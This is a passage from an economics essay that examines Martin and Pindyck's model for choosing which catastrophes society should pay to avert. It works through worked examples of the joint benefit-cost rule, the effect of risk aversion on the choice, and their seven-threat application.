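The average death rate of 4% is based on the 1918 flu, which Martin and Pindyck say killed 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States. This is far too high for the United States, where the usual count is about 675,000 deaths in a population of about 103 million, or 0.65%. Martin and Pindyck also cite an estimate of 6.5%, which looks like 6.5 per thousand misread as a percentage. They make a similar error for the 1957 flu, giving a death rate of 0.64% when the 116,000 deaths came to about 0.07% of Americans. If the average pandemic killed 0.65% of people, w in the low-risk case would be 1.8% instead of 9.5%.

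COVID-19 was still spreading when Martin and Pindyck finished their paper. It went on to kill roughly 1.2 million Americans, or 0.36% of the population. Together, COVID-19 and the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 killed about 1.1% of the population in a little over a century, or 0.01% a year. The low-risk case assumes a death rate eight times as high. At the historical American rate, w is about 1.4%. The 1918 flu was deadlier elsewhere, killing perhaps 50 million people worldwide, and w is just under 4% when calculated from global death tolls.

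For w to be 10%, future pandemics would have to be several times as deadly as those of the past hundred years. A single century may be a poor guide to the risk of a much worse pandemic, and Martin and Pindyck mention faster travel, drug-resistant bacteria and a study of 335 emerging diseases that found new ones appearing more often between 1940 and 2004. But this evidence concerns frequency more than deadliness.

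Their policy conclusion is more secure than their numerical estimate. Even 1.4% of American consumption was about $190 billion in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. Martin and Pindyck also cite studies that found ways to reduce pandemic risk greatly, though not to eliminate it, for much less than their estimates of w.

### Whether the VSL can carry this much weight

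The VSL is based on people's choices about small risks, so it doesn't measure what they would pay to escape a large one. Martin and Pindyck suggest that this amount might be much more than the VSL, but one study they cite put the VSL at $8.4 million and the most a person would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000. The second figure is lower because people can't pay more than they have. The problem is limited for pandemics, since even a severe one would kill only a few per cent of people, and Martin and Pindyck use the VSL only to set s.

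Adding up the VSL across a country is more problematic. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the total for all Americans is about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They accept that this overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives. Reducing s from 7 to 3 roughly halves w for pandemics, to about 4% in the low-risk case and 9% in the high-risk case.

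The value of s can also change which threats society should avert. In an example with a mega-virus and nuclear terrorism, Pindyck and Martin assume that averting each costs 5% of consumption. With η = 4 and s = 7, society should avert both, but with s = 3 it should avert only nuclear terrorism.

However, the model's value of life is lower than the official VSL. At $9.7 million per death, a yearly risk of 0.08% comes to about $7,800 per person, or 19% of annual consumption. The model's figure is half that, 9.5%, mainly because it applies the multiple of 7 to discounted future consumption, worth about 20 years of present consumption, while the estimates behind the multiple use an undiscounted total of 40 years.

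### People who are never born

Martin and Pindyck say that their model takes no position on whether natural population growth is good or bad. Martin and Pindyck's 2019 draft had treated it as bad, since each extra person adds negative utility when η is above 1. They dropped this in 2020 because a large enough constant in the utility function would reverse it. The constant has no effect on w, which is easier to see if we rewrite the expression inside the welfare sum as

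N* × u(C) − (N* − N) × s × C^(1−η)

Adding a constant to u changes only the first term. The change is the same whether or not society averts pandemics, because N* is the population without any catastrophic deaths.

In the second term, the model counts each person who is never born because of a pandemic as a loss equal to a death. After a pandemic, the population resumes its growth from a lower base, so the gap between N* and N keeps widening. It never closes, even after the victims would have died of old age, because by then it consists of the descendants they would have had.

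Population growth can therefore make a large difference to w. In the 2017 example, at η = 2, Pindyck and Martin find that w for the mega-virus is 14.8% with a constant population and 26.5% if the population grows by 2% a year, partly because later pandemics would kill more people. In the low-risk case of the 2021 article, where growth is 1%, the unborn affect w less. Leaving out victims' descendants and counting only the 40 or so years that a typical victim would still have lived would reduce w from 9.5% to roughly 7.5%.

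## Choosing which threats to avert

Society can now restate each threat's w and τ in units of welfare. The utility cost K has the same form as B: K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. If a programme takes 10% of consumption and η is 2, K is 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.111, so paying for the programme raises total harm by 11.1%. The task is to find the set of threats whose removal leaves the least total harm, including the harm added by paying for it.

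### The joint rule

Total harm is the discounted expected value of C^(1−η), summed over all time. It comes to 1/D if society does nothing. Averting a set of threats raises D by the sum of their a's. Since each B is a/D, the new rate is D × (1 + the sum of the B's). Paying for the programmes multiplies consumption by (1 − τ) once for each threat in the set, which multiplies C^(1−η) by (1 + K) once for each. Total harm is then

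(1/D) × (product of the (1 + K)'s) / (1 + sum of the B's)

The factor 1/D is the same whichever set society chooses, so the least harmful set is the one that makes

V = (1 + sum of the B's) / (product of the (1 + K)'s)

as large as possible. This is the joint rule. Martin and Pindyck call it Result 2 and sum it up as "benefits add, costs multiply". V is 1 if society does nothing, and a set with a V of 1.25 cuts total harm by a fifth.

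Suppose each of two threats has a w of 20% and a τ of 10%, and η is 2. Then each B is 0.25 and each K is 0.111. Averting one threat gives a V of 1.25/1.111 = 1.125, and averting both gives 1.5/1.235 = 1.215, so society should avert both. At η = 2, a V of 1.215 is equivalent to a permanent 21.5% rise in consumption. For other values of η, the equivalent rise is V^(1/(η−1)) − 1.

Costs multiply because each programme takes a share of what remains after paying for the others, and because people with less feel each further loss more. If costs added, paying for ten programmes with a K of 0.111 each would raise harm by 111%, but because they multiply, it raises harm by 187%.

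The joint rule is exact only when the B's add exactly. In the two-date example they don't, and an analyst who added them anyway would wrongly rank averting both threats below doing nothing. When the B's don't add, the analyst has to calculate the benefit of each set directly and use it as the numerator.

### The hurdle

Suppose society has settled on averting some threats and is considering one more, with benefit B and cost K. Adding it raises the numerator of V by B and multiplies the denominator by 1 + K. V goes up if

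1 + (sum of the others' B's) + B > (1 + K) × (1 + sum of the others' B's)

which simplifies to

B/K > 1 + sum of the others' B's

The right-hand side is the hurdle. If society averts nothing else, the hurdle is 1 and the condition is the same as the separate test, because B exceeds K whenever w exceeds τ. Every other threat that society averts raises the hurdle by that threat's B.

Averting a threat with a large benefit makes the next programme harder to justify, because less harm is left for it to remove. In an example with η = 3, threat 1 has a w of 60% and a τ of 20%, and threat 2 has a w of 20% and a τ of 10%. Both easily pass the separate test. In units of welfare, threat 1 has a B of 5.25 and a K of 0.56, and threat 2 has a B of 0.56 and a K of 0.23.

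| Society averts | 1 + sum of B's | Product of (1 + K)'s | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| threat 1 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 |
| threat 2 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| both | 6.81 | 1.93 | 3.53 |

Averting threat 1 divides total harm by 6.25. Averting threat 2 as well would cut the remaining harm by only 8%, but paying for it would raise that harm by 23%. Threat 2 has a B/K of 2.4, far below the hurdle of 6.25, so society should avert threat 1 but not threat 2.

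Averting every threat that passes the separate test would leave this society worse off by about 6% of its consumption for ever, because it would pay 10% to avert threat 2, and doing so is worth only about 4% once threat 1 has been averted. Threat 2 would need a w above 36% to justify its 10% cost. At η = 2, with the same w and τ for threat 1, the threshold would be only 22%.

The hurdle doesn't include the costs of the other programmes. Paying for them makes people poorer, but as the two-date example showed, that scales the next programme's benefit and cost equally. Instead of using the hurdle, a team could recalculate B for threat 2 assuming threat 1 is gone, and compare the result, 0.56/6.25 = 0.09, with the K of 0.23. The two methods always lead to the same decision, but a team that recalculates B and then also applies the hurdle counts the same effect twice.

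A greater benefit from averting one threat can also make it no longer worthwhile to avert others that society would otherwise avert. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this at η = 2 with three threats that cost 20%, 10% and 5% of consumption to avert. They hold w at 50% for threat 2 and 20% for threat 3, and raise it for threat 1.

| w for threat 1 | Society should avert |
|---|---|
| below 36% | threats 2 and 3 |
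| 36% to 73% | all three |
| 73% to 89% | threats 1 and 2 |
| above 89% | threat 1 only |

Martin and Pindyck put the changes at 30%, 70% and 90%, but the joint rule gives the figures in the table. At 73%, Threat 3 is no longer among the threats to avert, even though its own benefit and cost haven't changed and its benefit is still four times its cost.

### How to find the best set

The hurdle is never below 1, so a threat with a B/K of 1 or less can't clear it, whatever else society averts. Martin and Pindyck call this Result 3, or "Do No Harm": society should never avert a threat whose w is no greater than its τ. Their own proof compares V directly. For any set of other threats, adding a threat with benefit B and cost K gives a numerator of

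1 + B + (sum of the others' B's)

which is no larger than

(1 + B) × (1 + sum of the others' B's)

Dividing by the costs shows that the new V is at most (1 + B)/(1 + K) times the old one. If B is no greater than K, that factor is at most 1, so adding the threat can't increase V.

Result 3 lets an analyst shorten the list before comparing sets. The full procedure is:

1. Estimate w for each threat with all the others present, estimate τ, and convert them to B and K.
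2. Discard every threat whose w is no greater than its τ.
3. Calculate V for every possible set of the remaining threats, including the empty set.
4. Choose the set with the highest V.

With N threats left, there are 2^N possible sets to avert, because each threat is either in or out. Seven threats give 128 sets and ten give 1,024, which a spreadsheet can handle. Twenty give about a million, which a computer can still handle easily. Obtaining the estimates is much harder than doing the calculation.

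Discarding threats that fail the separate test is safe only if the analyst takes the other threats into account when calculating each w. Background risk raises w when η is above 1, so a threat can fail the test when valued alone but pass when the others are included. Discarding it based on the lower figure could remove a threat that belongs in the best set to avert.

Result 4 gives several facts that help in checking an answer. If at least one threat has a w above its τ, society should avert something, though not necessarily that threat, because averting that threat alone would beat doing nothing. If the best set includes one threat, it must also include any other threat with a higher w and a lower τ, since otherwise society could do better by swapping the two. So if one threat has both the highest w and the lowest τ on the list, and its w exceeds its τ, society should avert it. These facts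 help little when the most damaging threats are also the most expensive to avert, which may well be common.

In a summary for general readers, MIT Sloan, the business school where Pindyck teaches, reports his view that society should not prevent some catastrophes at all. Society should not avert a threat that fails the separate test, whatever else it does. Whether it should avert a threat that passes the test but falls short of the hurdle depends on the other threats on the list. In the earlier example, society should avert threat 2 if the programme against threat 1 turned out to be impossible.

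### Taking the worst threat first

Choosing threats one at a time takes less work than checking every set, but Martin and Pindyck show that it can miss the best set. A government using this method would start with the threat it would avert if it could avert only one, then make the next best addition, and continue until nothing more is worth adding.

One example has a large threat and two identical smaller ones, with η = 2. For the large threat, w is 50% and τ is 33%, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. For each smaller threat, w is 37.5% and τ is 20%, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

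| Society averts | V |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 |
| one smaller threat | 1.28 |
| the large threat | 1.33 |
| all three | 1.37 |
| the large threat and one smaller | 1.39 |
| both smaller threats | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one threat, it should choose the large one. Averting all three is better still, but averting only the two smaller threats is best. Together, the smaller threats cost slightly more to avert than the large one (36% of consumption against 33%) and bring a larger benefit (a B of 1.2 against 1). Once society has averted them, averting the large threat is no longer worthwhile, because its B/K is only 2 and the hurdle is 2.2.

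A government that averts the large threat first never reaches this set. The hurdle is then 2, and a smaller threat clears it with a B/K of 2.4. Averting that threat raises the hurdle to 2.6, which the remaining smaller threat does not clear. The government stops at 1.39, and no single addition or removal would improve the result. To do better, it would have to replace the programme against the large threat with one against the remaining smaller threat.

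The order in which a government considers proposals can therefore determine which threats it averts. If it considers the two smaller threats first, it averts both and rejects the proposal to avert the large one. If it considers the large one first, it averts that and only one of the smaller ones. A government that already runs a programme should include stopping it among the options it compares, at least if most of the cost still lies ahead.

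In this example, though, averting the worst threat first loses little. The difference between 1.39 and 1.41 is worth about 1.5% of consumption, and it disappears if w for the large threat is 51% instead of 50%. Nobody can estimate w that precisely. It makes sense to list all the sets whose V is close to the best and choose among them on other grounds, such as which programmes are more likely to work.

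The best set also depends on the assumption that each programme takes a share of whatever consumption is left. If each took a share of the original amount, the two smaller programmes would together take 40% instead of 36%, and their V would fall from 1.41 to 1.32. Averting only the large threat would then be best, with a V of 1.33.

### Ranking by benefit-cost ratio

In the three-threat example, a government that ranked threats by benefit-cost ratio (B/K) and stopped at the hurdle would choose correctly, because the smaller threats have the higher ratio, 2.4 against 2. The example therefore doesn't count against averting threats in descending order of that ratio, although Martin and Pindyck cite it for that purpose in their conclusion.

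The ranking does fail in another example, given in a footnote. One threat is cheap to avert, with a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and the other is expensive, with a B of 36 and a K of 4. Their B/K ratios are 20 and 9, so the ranking puts the cheap threat first. Averting it gives a V of 9/1.4, or 6.43. The hurdle is then 9, equal to the expensive threat's ratio, so averting that threat as well would leave V at 6.43. Averting only the expensive threat gives a higher V of 37/5, or 7.4.

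At η = 4, these figures describe one threat that is cheap to avert, with a w of 52% and a τ of 11%, and one that is expensive to avert, with a w of 70% and a τ of 42%. The ranking fails because a ratio measures the return per unit of cost, not the programme's total benefit. That doesn't matter when society can go on to fund the next programme down the list. Here, though, averting either threat raises the hurdle for the other so far that society gains nothing, or loses, by averting both. It should therefore avert the one with the higher (1 + B)/(1 + K). The answer changes if society can remove part of the expensive threat, a case that falls under partial measures.

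Ranking by ratio is still a reasonable way to get a first answer, and an analyst with a long list could start there and then try swapping programmes. The ranking goes wrong when single programmes are very large, which is also when a mistake does the most harm.

### Many small threats

When there are many small threats, the joint rule limits how many to avert, but the separate test does not. Martin and Pindyck consider many identical, independent threats, each with a w of 2% and a τ of 1.5%.

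If society averts m of them, V is (1 + mB)/(1 + K)^m. Treating m as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives the best m:

m = 1/log(1 + K) − 1/B

where log is the natural logarithm. At η = 2, B is 0.0204 and K is 0.0152, and the best number is 17. At η = 3 it is 9, and at η = 4 it is 6. (Martin and Pindyck print K as 0.031 at η = 4, where it should be 0.046, but their answer of 6 is right.)

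Society stops averting threats once the hurdle exceeds B/K. At η = 2, B/K is 1.34 for each threat, and each threat averted raises the hurdle by 0.0204. The hurdle is 1.33 after 16 threats, so a 17th is worth averting, but it is 1.35 after 17, so an 18th is not. At η = 3, B/K is almost the same but each B is twice as large, so the hurdle rises twice as fast and society stops after about half as many threats.

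Averting too many threats can be worse than averting none. At η = 2, averting 17 threats costs 23% of consumption and leaves society as well off as a permanent 4% rise in consumption would. Averting 38 brings no gain, and averting 50 is worse than doing nothing, by about 5% of consumption.

The answer of 17 doesn't depend on how many threats exist, provided there are at least 17 and each w is 2%. But w itself depends on the number of threats. A society that faces 200 small threats has more background risk than one that faces 50, so its w for each would be higher, and it should avert more of them.

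### Small threats that crowd out a large one

Martin and Pindyck show that when one large threat is added to many small ones, the small threats can make the large one not worth averting, even though it passes the separate test. Dealing with the large threat first and spending what is left on the small ones can therefore be a mistake.

Let b and k be the utility benefit and cost of each small threat, and B and K those of the large one. Suppose the supply of small threats is large enough that society stops averting them because of the hurdle and not because it runs out. It then compares the best it can do with small threats alone,

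the maximum over m of (1 + mb)/(1 + k)^m

with the best it can do if it also averts the large one,

the maximum over m of (1 + B + mb)/[(1 + K)(1 + k)^m]

Working out both maximums shows that society should avert the large threat only if

B/log(1 + K) > b/log(1 + k)

Averting the large threat brings the same benefit as averting B/b small ones, and society would drop that many small programmes to make room for it. The condition therefore compares the cost of averting the large threat with the cost of those small programmes.

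In Martin and Pindyck's illustration, η is 4, and each small threat has a w of 1% and a τ of 0.5%. Suppose a large threat has a w of 8% and a τ of 5%. Averting it gives a benefit B of 0.28, about the same as averting nine small threats. Averting those nine would cost about 4.5% of consumption instead of 5%, so society should avert them and not the large one. A large threat that costs 5% to avert is worth averting only if its w is at least 8.7%. If the small threats cost only 0.25% each, that minimum rises to 15%.

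These results hold only if there are many small threats. Society would have to avert about 34 of them in the 0.5% case, and about 100 in the 0.25% case, before the hurdle became too high to justify averting more. If there were only ten such threats, averting all of them would raise the hurdle to just 1.3. A large threat with a w of 8% and a τ of 5% has a B/K of 1.7, so it would easily clear that hurdle.

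### How the best set changes with risk aversion

According to the last part of Result 4, with every w and τ held fixed, society should avert exactly one threat once risk aversion, η, is high enough. That threat is the one with the highest (1 − τ)/(1 − w). If several threats tie, society should avert any one of them.

This happens because at high η the largest benefit is far greater than the others. In the three-threat example, the large threat has a w of 50% and each smaller one a w of 37.5%. The large threat's B is 1.7 times that of a smaller one at η = 2, about 7.5 times at η = 10, and about 87 times at η = 21. Society's willingness to pay to avert a whole set therefore falls towards the largest single w in it. Society still has to pay for every programme, so every programme except the one against the largest threat adds cost but almost no benefit.

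The best set can change several times before that point. For the three-threat example, the table gives the permanent rise in consumption worth as much as averting each set.

| Society averts | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one smaller threat | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| the large threat | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| the large threat and one smaller | 50% | 39% | 26% |
| both smaller threats | 50% | 41% | 30% |
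| all three | 61% | 37% | 14% |

The value of averting a single threat doesn't depend on η, because w and τ are fixed, but the value of averting two or more together falls as η rises. Society should avert all three threats if η is below about 1.8, only the two smaller ones if η is between 1.8 and 2.6, and only the large one if η is above 2.6. As η rises, the large threat therefore leaves the best set and then returns.

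Martin and Pindyck find the same pattern in a larger experiment. They drew w and τ for eight threats at random between 0 and 50% and found the best set to avert at each level of risk aversion, η. With η between 1 and 1.1, society should avert every threat whose w exceeds its τ. At η = 3 it should avert three threats, at η = 4 two, and at η = 5 only one, which they call the "doomsday" catastrophe. That threat isn't in the best set at η = 3 or η = 4, but it is again at lower values.

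Several of these changes fall within Martin and Pindyck's range of 2 to 5 for η, so two governments with the same estimates of every benefit and cost could reasonably choose different threats. But holding w fixed while η changes is artificial, because w depends on η in the full model. For the mega-virus, for example, raising η from 2 to 4 nearly doubled w. To see how risk aversion affects the choice, an analyst has to recalculate every w at each value of η before applying the joint rule.

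## When each threat can safely be judged on its own

An analyst doesn't always have to compare every set of threats. The joint rule needs a benefit and a cost for each threat, and the costs are often little better than guesses. In many cases the analyst can judge most of the threats one at a time, and under some assumptions all of them.

### Valuing each threat twice

A threat is worth averting if its B/K exceeds the hurdle, which is 1 plus the B's of the other threats that society averts. The analyst doesn't yet know which threats those will be, but the hurdle can't be lower than 1 or higher than 1 plus the B's of all the others. This gives a simple screen:

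- If B/K is above the highest possible hurdle, the threat belongs in the best set, whatever else society does.
- If B/K is 1 or less, it never does.
- If B/K is in between, the analyst has to look at the other threats.

Repeating the screen shortens the list further, because each threat known to be in the best set raises the lowest possible hurdle for the rest, and each threat ruled out lowers the highest possible hurdle. Suppose that in the earlier example, with η = 2 and costs of 20%, 10% and 5%, the w's are 80%, 50% and 20%.

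| | B | K | B/K | Highest possible hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat 1 | 4.00 | 0.250 | 16.0 | 2.25 |
| Threat 2 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 9.0 | 5.25 |
| Threat 3 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 4.75 | 6.00 |

Threats 1 and 2 clear their highest hurdles, so society should avert both. Threat 3 is undecided in the first round. In the second round, its hurdle is exactly 6 because society will certainly avert the other two. Threat 3 doesn't clear that hurdle, so the best set is threats 1 and 2, which the analyst has found without comparing any sets.

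Dividing a threat's B by its highest hurdle gives, as before, the benefit of averting it with all the others gone. For threat 3 this is 0.25/6, or 0.042, which corresponds to a w of 4%. Averting it costs 5%. The screen therefore amounts to running the separate test twice, once with every other threat present and once with every other avertable threat gone. Society should avert a threat that passes both times and leave one that fails both times. (Threats that nobody can avert stay in the background throughout.)

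The screen cannot determine which threats to avert in the example of one large threat and two smaller ones. The large threat has a w of 50% with the others present and 31% with them gone, and averting it costs 33%. For each smaller threat, the figures are 37.5%, 19% and 20%. All three threats pass the first test and fail the second, so only the full comparison shows that society should avert the two smaller ones.

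How often this happens depends on the total benefit at stake. Suppose ten threats have the same w. The table gives the highest cost at which one of them belongs in the best set, whatever society does about the other nine.

| η | If each w is 1% | If each w is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.99% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.96% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.92% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.79% | 2.7% |

If each w is 1%, the separate test can give the wrong answer only when the cost is just below the benefit. If each w is 10% and η = 4, it can give the wrong answer even when the benefit is more than three times the cost.

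### Bounds from the benefit-cost ratio

Aurland-Bredesen (2020) developed a similar method in *The Benefit-Cost Ratio as a Decision Criteria When Managing Catastrophes* (*Environmental and Resource Economics*), for programmes that can remove part of a threat. Removing a fraction p of it cuts the arrival rate by that fraction and costs pτ, so half the protection takes half the tax. If society deals with only one threat, it should choose p to make (1 + pB)(1 − pτ)^(η−1) as large as possible, which gives

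p = (1/η) × [1/τ − (η − 1)/B]

If the result is 1 or more, it is best to remove the threat completely, and if it is 0 or less, it is best to do nothing. Some action is worthwhile if the benefit-cost ratio B/τ exceeds η − 1, and complete removal is worthwhile if the ratio is at least η(1 + B) − 1.

Each threat has two values of p. The upper bound uses B with all the other threats present. The lower bound uses B as if the threat were the only one, so calculating it requires no information about the others. Aurland-Bredesen proves that the willingness to pay for a programme, and the best scale for it, lie between the values calculated in these two ways, whatever society does about the other threats. If the lower bound is 1 or more, society should remove the threat completely. If it is between 0 and 1, society should remove at least that fraction of the threat. If the upper bound is 0 or less,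 society should leave the threat alone.

The bounds can also help set the order of work. If each of one threat's bounds is higher than the corresponding bound for another, the first threat should always get the larger programme. If one threat ranks above all the others in this way and is worth removing completely, society can safely start with it. This partly justifies taking the worst threat first, a method that can otherwise miss the best set of threats to avert.

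Two rounds are enough to decide which of Martin and Pindyck's seven threats to avert. At η = 2, the first round shows that five threats belong in the best set. Once the analyst removes these five from the background, the second round rules out the other two. At η = 4, the first round settles four threats and the second settles the other three. Both results match the full comparison of all 128 sets.

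Aurland-Bredesen also calculates that, for a new threat with the same amount of background risk, the bounds would give some guidance for 90% of the possible combinations of benefit and cost at η = 2, and for 76% at η = 4. These figures are generous because they include cases where the bounds show only that society should do something. The calculation also gives every combination equal weight, although the hard decisions are those where costs are close to benefits.

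In the example with one large threat and two smaller ones, the bounds do slightly better than the all-or-nothing screen. They show that society should remove at least 40% of the large threat and at least a third of each smaller one. The joint solution is to remove half of the large threat and five sixths of each smaller one, which is worth nearly 3% more consumption than averting only the two smaller ones. The example doesn't show whether half the protection would actually cost half as much.

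Besides leaving some cases undecided, the method works only when η is above 1. It applies to lost consumption, so it would need changes for threats that mainly kill people or could end humanity. The upper bound also requires an estimate of total background risk, which is hard to get. Aurland-Bredesen's closing advice includes the claim that any project passing the cost-benefit test improves welfare, but that is safe to assume only if the test values the threat as though the others were gone. In the earlier example with η = 3, threat 2 passed the test with threat 1 present but wasn't worth averting once threat 1 was gone.

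### Logarithmic utility

At η = 1 the two valuations are equal, so the separate test is always right. Martin and Pindyck call this Result 5. The proof is short because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Each catastrophe multiplies consumption by z and so adds log z to utility, however rich people are and whatever else has happened. Under the power law, log consumption falls by 1/β on average. Discounted welfare is then

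W = (g − the sum of λᵢ/βᵢ)/δ² + (the sum of log(1 − τᵢ))/δ

where the first sum covers the threats that remain and the second covers those that society averts. Averting threat i adds λᵢ/(βᵢδ²) to welfare, and paying for it subtracts −log(1 − τᵢ)/δ. Neither amount depends on any other threat. The two are equal when τᵢ equals wᵢ, where

wᵢ = 1 − e^(−λᵢ/(βᵢδ))

For the mega-virus, w is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, with or without the other six threats. The w's combine in the same way as costs, by compounding rather than adding. Two threats with w's of 10% have a joint w of 19%, because giving up 10% twice leaves 81%.

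This result holds only if each programme costs a share of the consumption left after paying for the others. Suppose instead that costs add, so that in the two-date example one programme takes 25% of consumption at each date and two take 50%. Both pass the separate test, because at η = 1 society would give up 29% to avert either catastrophe. Averting both reduces consumption from 100 to 50 at each date, which is as good as doing nothing and consuming 100 and then 25. Averting only one is better, since it leaves 75 and then 37.5.

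### Costs that slow growth

The separate test is also exact at any level of risk aversion if averting a threat reduces the growth rate of consumption rather than its level. Martin and Pindyck report this in two footnotes and credit a referee for pointing it out.

Suppose averting threat i slows growth by cᵢ a year. Slower growth lowers D, the rate at which discounted expected harm shrinks, by (η − 1)cᵢ. Removing the threat raises D by aᵢ. After society averts a set of threats,

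new D = D + the sum, over the set, of [aᵢ − (η − 1)cᵢ]

Total harm is 1 divided by the new D, so society wants this rate to be as high as possible. Each threat has its own term in the sum, and society should avert threat i if its term is positive, which happens when aᵢ/(η − 1) exceeds cᵢ.

The left-hand side is society's willingness to pay, measured in growth. To avert the mega-virus, society would give up half a percentage point of growth a year at η = 2 and a full point at η = 4. The other threats don't affect these figures, even though at η = 4 they more than double w, the share of consumption society would give up.

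So large projects aren't necessarily interdependent. In the full model, the interdependence arises because protection is paid for with a share of consumption, while its benefit is faster expected growth. How far we can rely on Martin and Pindyck's result depends on whether protection is actually paid for that way.

Martin and Pindyck think it reasonable to express benefits as changes in growth but much less reasonable to do so for costs, and they note that economists usually model both as changes in level. They seem to be right about costs for the measures they have in mind. Inspecting shipping containers or keeping a vaccine factory ready takes money from the first year, and roughly the same share of output each year afterwards. A programme that slowed growth by half a percentage point would instead reduce consumption by 0.5% after one year, 22% after fifty and 39% after a hundred. The cost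 of a factory is unlikely to grow like that, but the cost of a rule that holds back investment or research might, because its effects accumulate.

A real list could include both kinds of programme. An analyst can judge those that slow growth separately, because each adds or subtracts its own amount in the numerator of V. But averting the threats they address still removes harm, which raises the hurdle for the programmes that take a share of consumption.

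### When risk aversion is below 1

Below η = 1, where background risk lowers w, the interaction reverses, and averting one threat makes it more worthwhile to avert another.

The hurdle is still 1 plus the sum of the other threats' B's, but B is negative when η is below 1. (K is negative too, so B/K stays positive.) Each threat that society averts therefore lowers the hurdle for the next.

In the two-date example with η = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of consumption. Society would give up 22.8% of consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other remains, and 27.1% if the other were gone. If averting each one costs 24%, both fail the separate test, and a government that considered either programme alone would reject it. But averting both is the best choice. The square roots of consumption at the two dates add up to 1.5 if society does nothing, 1.488 if it averts one catastrophe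 and 1.52 if it averts both.

The rule that society should never avert a threat whose w is no greater than its τ therefore fails below η = 1, at least when w assumes that all the other threats are present. The two-valuation screen still works, although the valuation with the others present is now the lower of the two. A threat that passes both with the others present and with them gone belongs in the best set, and one that fails both times doesn't.

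With other utility functions, a society's relative risk aversion can be above 1 at some times and below 1 at others. Under exponential utility, for instance, it is proportional to consumption, so a rich society could start above 1 and fall below it after a run of catastrophes.

### What the evidence says about η

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) is the largest survey of estimates, covering 1,021 from 92 studies that inferred risk aversion from consumption and asset returns. Researchers tend to publish large and statistically significant estimates, and correcting for this reduces the average to about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Economists often assume much higher values. The most common value in models is 10, according to the same researchers' 2022 working paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*.

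An average of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, but Elminejad and colleagues reject it as support for the separate test because their estimates concern only people's dislike of risk. The usual utility function makes the same number also describe dislike of changes in consumption over time. *Why wait?* (2026) shows that this is because a rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra unit by the same amount whether the rise comes from luck or from growth over time.

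Barro's utility function separates dislike of risk from dislike of changes in consumption over time, which is measured by σ. Under it, people regard a risky future as equivalent to a safe one with slower growth. Each threat lowers that safe growth rate by a fixed amount, which depends partly on dislike of risk. But protection lowers the level of consumption, and σ determines how people trade the level against growth. The joint rule still holds, with σ in place of η when converting w and τ into B and K. Averting one threat raises the hurdle for the next if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1. At σ = 1 the separate test is exact, however much people dislike risk.

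Evidence on saving is therefore more relevant to the hurdle than evidence on gambling or insurance. Elminejad and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Havranek that implies a σ of about 3. But almost all the studies in that survey used the single-number utility function, so they can't show that σ differs from dislike of risk. Barro prefers a σ of 0.5, which would reverse the interaction. The choice has large effects in climate economics too. Hogan and Wagner separated the two numbers in the DICE model in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty* (2020) and found that attitudes to change over time mattered more than risk aversion.

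The best support for a single value of η comes from Britain. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, estimated η from income tax schedules, saving, consumer demand and insurance. The four methods gave compatible answers, with a central estimate of 1.5 and a confidence interval that excluded 1, the value in official British guidance at the time. The tax method assumes that governments set rates to demand an equal sacrifice from rich and poor, so it measures attitudes to inequality. Acland and Greenberg, in *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, note that analysts use η to decide both how much weight to give gains to poorer people and how much to discount the future. Martin and Pindyck's model has no gap between rich and poor, so attitudes to inequality are relevant to it only if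 they reveal the same η.

Estimates based on risky choices alone vary widely. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) infers risk aversion from the crops that farmers planted in more than 2,000 counties. The median estimate was about 4 in both 1889 and 1899, and more than three quarters of counties were above 1. But over a tenth had estimates below zero, which would mean that farmers there preferred more risk. Some of this spread may be noise. According to *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), when people's choices are partly random, the usual utility function can imply that someone with a higher η is more likely to pick the riskier option.

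Most of this evidence puts the relevant number above 1, so averting one threat probably makes the next less worthwhile. The size of the effect is much less certain. For ten threats with w's of 10%, moving from Groom and Maddison's 1.5 to the 4 in Martin and Pindyck's high case lowers the safe cost limit from 6.9% to 2.7%. An analyst can run the screen at both values to see which threats that disagreement affects.

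## A worked choice among seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the full method to the seven threats that the mega-virus example came from. For each threat, they estimated an arrival rate, an average loss and the cost of averting it, then found the best set to avert at two levels of risk aversion. They call the numbers rough and largely illustrative, and several are guesses.

### Where the inputs came from

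| Threat | λ | Average loss of consumption | β | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 5 | 2% |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4 | 4% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 17 | 3% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 32 | 3% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 100 | 2% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 100 | 2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

For the mega-virus, Martin and Pindyck found several authors who called another great pandemic likely but none who gave a probability. They assumed a chance of about 20% over ten years, and based the loss on the death toll of the 1918 flu, converted to lost consumption. The programme would screen travellers and maintain the capacity to make vaccines quickly. They knew of no estimate of its cost, so they used 2% as their best guess.

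A climate catastrophe here means warming of 5 to 7°C. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) surveyed 22 studies that put the chance of this by 2100 at around 5 to 10%. Martin and Pindyck chose a more pessimistic figure, 20% within 50 or 60 years. They based the cost of averting it on studies that estimated the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, at 1 to 3% of GDP. They doubled the midpoint to get 4%, because they assumed that holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million would cost twice as much.

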